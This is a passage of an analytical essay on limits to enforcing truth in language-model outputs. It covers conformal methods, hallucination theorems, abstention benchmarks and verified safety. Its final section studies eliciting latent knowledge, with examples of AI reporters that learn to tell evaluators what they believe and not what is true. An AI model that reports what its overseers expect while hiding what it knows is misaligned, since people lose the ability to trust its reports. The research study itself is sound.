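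One cause is that many methods treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of a line, so the probability of a statement is always 1 minus the probability of its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. A model has no basis for accepting either this statement or its negation, but a classifier with two categories must label it true or false, often with high confidence. The study found that models represent such statements differently from both true and false ones, and that falsehood isn't just the reverse of truth. Pushing the hidden state of an invented claim to the "true" side of a threshold doesn't make the claim true, so it would be better to abstain.

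The labels are a second cause. Researchers label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false because they can check a map, but the model may never have learned anything about Bissau. A classifier fitted to such examples may learn to predict the researchers' labels rather than what the model knows.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fit separate classifiers for true, false and neither, then use conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible labels instead of one. At a 90% setting, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, on average over statements like those used for calibration. If the classifiers are unsure, the set can contain two or three labels. This guarantees only an average rate on similar statements, whereas a hard constraint covers every output.

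### Do factual and faithful states overlap?

In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to steer a model towards text that is both factual and faithful. They call a text factual if it agrees with verifiable facts, and faithful if it follows the user's request and doesn't contradict itself. They found that methods which improve one property often harm the other. They use their method, SPACE, to look for hidden states with both properties, and claim to prove that such states must exist.

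The proof treats the factual states and the faithful states as two closed convex sets, F and G, each with at least one member. It also assumes that for any v in F, any u in G and any weight λ from 0 to 1, the mixture

w = λv + (1 − λ)u

belongs to both sets. From this, the paper concludes that F and G overlap, using a theorem about separating convex sets with a plane.

The assumption implies that the two sets are equal. When λ = 0, the mixture is u, so every faithful state is also factual. When λ = 1, the mixture is v, so every factual state is also faithful. Restricting λ to values strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same result. Those mixtures still belong to both sets by assumption, and because the sets are closed, so do the limits u and v as λ approaches 0 and 1.

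There is no reason to expect the sets to be equal. A model can answer faithfully from a passage that contains an error, as in the example of Sherlock Holmes's address. The paper's results also fit poorly with equal sets. The table gives scores on PDTB and TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues use PDTB to test whether a model understands how events in a text relate. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and its score combines how truthful and how informative the answers are.

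| Method | DeepSeek 7B (PDTB / TruthfulQA) | Qwen2 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 15.1 / 59.5 | 26.5 / 54.8 | 17.4 / 57.6 |
| Further training on PDTB | 20.1 / 46.8 | 27.8 / 46.1 | 23.7 / 46.1 |
| Further training on TruthfulQA | 3.5 / 64.3 | 15.2 / 64.6 | 12.7 / 62.5 |
| SPACE | 23.0 / 71.9 | 44.6 / 75.8 | 26.1 / 67.1 |

On all three models, further training on either test improved that test's score and lowered the other. SPACE improved both scores by finding attention heads (parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) whose activations predict both properties, computing a direction from them, and adding it while the model runs. These results don't depend on the proof, and they suggest that some changes to hidden states can improve both scores.

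These results are weak evidence about other subjects, however. Wang and colleagues fitted SPACE on 20% of the data from the same two benchmarks and tested it on the rest. SPACE also raised the TruthfulQA scores of three other models by 3 to 7 points, but on the same tests. Language models fine-tuned for the purpose judged whether the answers were true and informative, so the measurement also relies on a learned notion of truth.

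### When a fallible constraint is still worth using

Supporters of learned constraints can reply that an imperfect constraint can still be useful. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. A learned classifier rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and a program withholds whatever it rejects. The user then sees 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 9%, but 7 right answers are withheld. The error rate falls whenever the classifier rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, even if nobody knows what features it uses.

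This argument is sound as long as the rates hold. Suppose the classifier has actually learned to recognise an encyclopedia's formal style, which often goes with accuracy. On a new topic where true and false texts are equally formal, it might reject 20% of both. The program would then withhold 20 answers, and the error rate would stay at 30%.

Projection demands more of a classifier than filtering does. A filter accepts or rejects answers that the model would have given anyway, and the classifier's error rate can be measured on those answers. Projection creates new points by moving each invalid output onto the boundary of the learned set, where the classifier can barely tell valid from invalid. Its error rate on ordinary examples may not hold there. Requiring a margin moves the corrected points away from the boundary but may also move them further from the training data.

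If the learned set is convex and the output is a list of numbers with a correct value, the earlier bound for false constraints still applies, so the constraint is fairly safe if the correct value is close to the set. But measuring this distance on examples only tells us about similar inputs, and for hidden states it isn't clear what the correct value would be. The practical test is to compare the final outputs with and without the correction, on labelled examples from topics not used to fit the constraint.

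## Whether truth can be stated as a constraint

A learned constraint can fail because the network has learned something other than the truth. But even a correct constraint with an exact projection is limited by the information the projection uses.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

A projection computes the corrected output from the input, the raw output and the constraint. If all three stay the same, so does the corrected output, as long as a fixed rule breaks any ties.

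If two possible worlds agree on all three but differ on some fact, the corrected output is the same in both. Whether it asserts or denies the fact, it is false in one of them. This holds for any distance measure. Choosing at random doesn't help much. A program that asserts the fact with probability p and otherwise denies it is wrong with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

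For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, British fact-checkers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. If a chatbot answers this question from its weights alone, the weights and the question are the same in September as in June, and so is a rule such as "name exactly one person". A correction based only on the weights, the question and the rule would therefore give the same result in both months, even though the answer "Keir Starmer" was true in June and false in September.

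The projected output can change with a fact if the fact affects the constraint. For example, a rule that the answer must match an official list of ministers changes when someone updates the list. Including today's news in the input also works, as does using a model trained after the fact changed. The argument therefore covers only facts that don't affect the input, the raw output or the constraint.

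The other option is to abstain. "I don't know who the prime minister is" is acceptable in both worlds because it makes no claim about who holds the office. A weaker claim can also be acceptable in both, such as "Keir Starmer was prime minister in early June 2026", which stays true whatever happened afterwards.

### Truths of arithmetic

The two-worlds argument doesn't cover mathematics, because 5 + 7 = 12 in every possible world. A constraint set containing exactly the true statements about whole numbers exists, but no program can test whether a given statement belongs to it. This follows from a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s.

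The theorem concerns statements built from addition, multiplication, "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". One can give each statement a code number, for instance by replacing its symbols with digits. A formula about numbers can then describe a property of statements, such as having more than ten symbols. Tarski's theorem is that no formula True(n) holds for exactly the code numbers of the true statements. The proof has three steps:

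1. Suppose there were such a formula. Then "not True(n)" would be a formula too.
2. For any formula F(n), one can construct a statement that is true exactly when F holds for the statement's own code number. Applying this to "not True(n)" gives a statement S that is true exactly when True does not hold for its code number.
3. But True was supposed to hold for the code number of S exactly when S is true. So S is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction.

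No program can decide which statements of arithmetic are true either, because arithmetic can describe every step of a program's run. For any program that always answers yes or no, some formula holds for exactly the numbers the program accepts. If a program accepted exactly the numbers that encode true statements, its formula would be True(n), which can't exist. The feasible set of arithmetic truths therefore has no membership test, which a projection needs.

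The theorem doesn't affect finite records, since a program can look through the whole list. It also doesn't affect some infinite sets of statements. Presburger arithmetic, for example, has addition and order but no multiplication, so it is too weak to describe how programs run, and a program can decide every statement in it. But deciding a statement can take extremely long. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) cites a lower bound of 2^(2^(cn)) steps for statements of length n, where c is a positive constant.

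Even logical consistency can lack a membership test. When rules use "every" and "some" over unlimited collections, no program can decide in every case whether one statement follows from others. The layers that constrain labels avoid this problem by listing the objects and writing out each rule for them.

A program can enforce a narrower constraint, such as permitting only statements that come with a proof it can check. Everything it accepts is then true if the axioms are true, but it rejects some true statements because they have no proof. A question that the axioms don't settle can still have a correct answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. An acceptable reply is that it "can be neither proved nor disproved" from the usual axioms.

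### Theorems about hallucination

Other theorems concern language models directly. Xu and colleagues claim to prove that any language model will hallucinate, which in their paper means giving a wrong answer to some question. They assume that every question has one right answer, given by a function that a program could compute. They then list the models in some family and define the right answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong. With three models and three questions, it could look like this:

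| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no |
| Model B | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Right answer | no | no | yes |

The construction defines the right answer to question 1 as the opposite of model A's answer, the right answer to question 2 as the opposite of model B's, and so on through an infinite list that includes each model after every amount of training. A refinement of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

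The proof is weak because it defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. It shows that every model fails in some imaginable world, but not that ours is such a world. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one. They also acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about arbitrary models does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database.

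Suzuki and colleagues object that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than 10,000 words and on no others. It fails on infinitely many possible questions, but its errors are rare if only one in a billion questions that users ask is that long. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given some knowledge of how long the questions are. But they assume nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so the data may have to cover nearly every question that users ask, which is hardly realistic.

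Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive an actual error rate. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule predicts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training data contain no errors and at most one such fact per document, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen claim is far more probable than the others. With a probability of at least 99%,

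hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, F is the number of true facts and H is the number of possible false ones. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for pieces of information differ from how often they occur in real text.

For example, suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, and false claims outnumber facts a million to one. Then M is 0.2 and the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19% of its texts.

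The share of facts that appear exactly once in training is a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact that never appeared there. A calibrated model has to give unseen claims roughly that much total probability. Since it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false claims.

Kalai and Vempala state that their theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Further training can reduce it but makes the model less well calibrated. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки*, a Russian-language summary of a report in *Nature*, describes a test in which recent models invented few or no academic references.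 The test appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed.

Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, minus the model's miscalibration and a term that is small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of statements about birthdays, a calibrated model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

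This bound applies to base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues point out that one can easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be far less useful than a chatbot. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still maintains that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues' example shows that this can't be true of every system that may decline to answer.

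### What abstention costs

Tests often discourage models from abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model that is only 10% sure should still guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. Answering with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it is better to abstain.

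Training can have the same effect. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only correct answers stopped two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from abstaining at all. Several methods that rewarded abstention made the models much less accurate, though the paper reports a better balance between accuracy and abstention with its own method.

Models with similar knowledge can have very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama declined to answer far more often, so it hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

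The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero. On a recent leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) notes that even the best score is far from the maximum of 100.

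Claude answered 68% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 22% wrong. For Gemini, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the figure in the title, but the article is a secondary source. If the figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, the results are roughly:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
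|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% | 54 |

On these estimates, Gemini answers fewer questions correctly but makes about a tenth as many errors. This would be a large change from November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest hallucination rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, presumably because it declined almost everything it couldn't answer.

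A program outside the model can also force it to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined such a program with instructions to abstain and reduced hallucination to between 0 and 4% on 50 questions. However, two of the three models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

### Removing claims until few texts contain errors

Abstaining from a whole answer discards the parts that are right. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that removes individual claims instead. It applies conformal prediction to whole texts, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply it to single statements.

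A program splits each text into claims and gives each one a confidence score. People then label the claims in a set of calibration texts as true or false. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that a claim counts as true if it follows from true statements. For each calibration text, the program finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. If a text has claims scored 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the claim scored 0.6 is false, the cutoff must be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim scored 0.3.

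Suppose there are 99 calibration texts and the user accepts a 10% chance that a new text contains a false claim. The program sorts the 99 cutoffs and uses the 90th smallest. If the new text comes from the same source as the others, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen cutoff is high enough, in which case all the remaining claims are true.

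The guarantee doesn't require accurate confidence scores. Poor scores only make the program remove more true claims, and a text with no claims left counts as free of errors. Stricter guarantees require more labeled calibration texts. With 99 texts, the method can guarantee 99% only by using the highest of their cutoffs. With fewer than 999, it can guarantee 99.9% only by deleting every claim.

The 90% is an average over all texts and possible calibration sets. If five sixths of the questions are about history and the rest about medicine, 98% of the history answers but only 50% of the medical ones could be free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the rate for one subject or user can differ greatly from the target, and that a large change in the questions can invalidate the guarantee. A change in the facts can also invalidate it, so if people labelled the calibration texts in June,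 the guarantee does not extend to questions about the prime minister in September.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls for proofs about what an AI system does, not only about the form of its output. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already leading Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded research programme based on the same idea.

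Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. They expect some AI systems to become at least as critical, and argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. They think safety guarantees are feasible and that systems with them could remain competitive.

A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can examine them. The world model can also allow for uncertain conditions. If the proof for a self-driving car covers every level of grip from dry road to ice, the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how slippery the road is, and it still holds when the wheels slip.

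The strongest reason for doubt is that the world model can be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that, under the model, the chance of a serious accident is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The proof then bounds the overall risk only at about 1%. More computation can't reduce that figure, because the missing information is about the world. By the two-worlds argument, the verifier returns the same proof whether or not the omitted danger exists.

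A second difficulty is specifying the constraint. "The voltage must stay below 240" has a clear membership test, but "nobody comes to harm" does not. If a network has to recognise harm, a proof that the constraint holds depends on whether the network has learned the concept correctly. Xu and colleagues consider programmed safety rules more powerful than training examples, but say that whether such rules can scale to real tasks is an open problem.

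Supporters can reply that engineers always rely on imperfect models and that an explicit model is easier to improve. This argument is convincing for power grids and computer programs, where people know most of the relevant rules. It is much less convincing for an AI system that talks to millions of people, since nobody has a model that predicts how those people will respond.

### Telling the truth or telling checkers what they believe

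Without a formal test for truth, developers can treat an answer as valid if careful human checkers accept it. But an AI system may know things that people can't check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training a system to report what it knows even when people can't check it, which they called eliciting latent knowledge.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes an example in which an AI system guards a diamond and people judge its work by looking at a camera image. A thief could steal the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. The system might have information that reveals the theft, so the developers train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about that information. The reporter could do well in training as a "direct translator", which reports what the system's internal states represent, or as a "human simulator",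 which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera image and reports that.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a similar example with computer code. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty. One reporter recognises whether the code works, and the other predicts the engineer's label:

| Training labels | Matches, reports whether the code works | Matches, predicts the engineer's label |
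|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Five predictable mistakes | 995 | 1,000 |

If all the labels are correct, training can't distinguish the two reporters, and if the engineer makes predictable mistakes, training favours the reporter that repeats them. When the code later has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest reporter identifies them, while the other calls the code correct.

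Friedl and colleagues prove both points in general form. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable given the system's own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn, every fully capable system ends up predicting the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator. This second result assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that do equally well in training, so it shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but not how likely dishonesty is. Both results also apply to systems that only answer questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025.

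Christiano and his colleagues considered several remedies. One is to have an expert stage thefts that fool the other observers, then label those thefts correctly. This penalises a reporter that simulates the observers, but not one that simulates the expert. Another is to favour simpler reporters, since looking up where the diamond is should be easier than simulating a person. But if the system represents the diamond as a vast number of atoms, simulating a person could be simpler than translating that representation into the diamond's location.

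A third proposal is to replace the guarding system with one that works differently. A direct translator should fail on the new system, as a translator of Chinese would fail on Japanese, while a human simulator would keep working. But a human simulator that returned nonsense whenever the system looked unfamiliar would also pass this test.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that varies the quality of the evaluator during training and tells the model how good it is. This encourages the model to learn how answers change as evaluation improves. After training, the model is asked for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator is available during training, so two models can agree at every level of evaluation they were trained on and still disagree when asked for those answers.

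The impossibility result covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on the system's internal workings might help. Anyone using such feedback needs separate evidence that it reflects what the system believes, since a probe can also detect the opinion of a character in the text.
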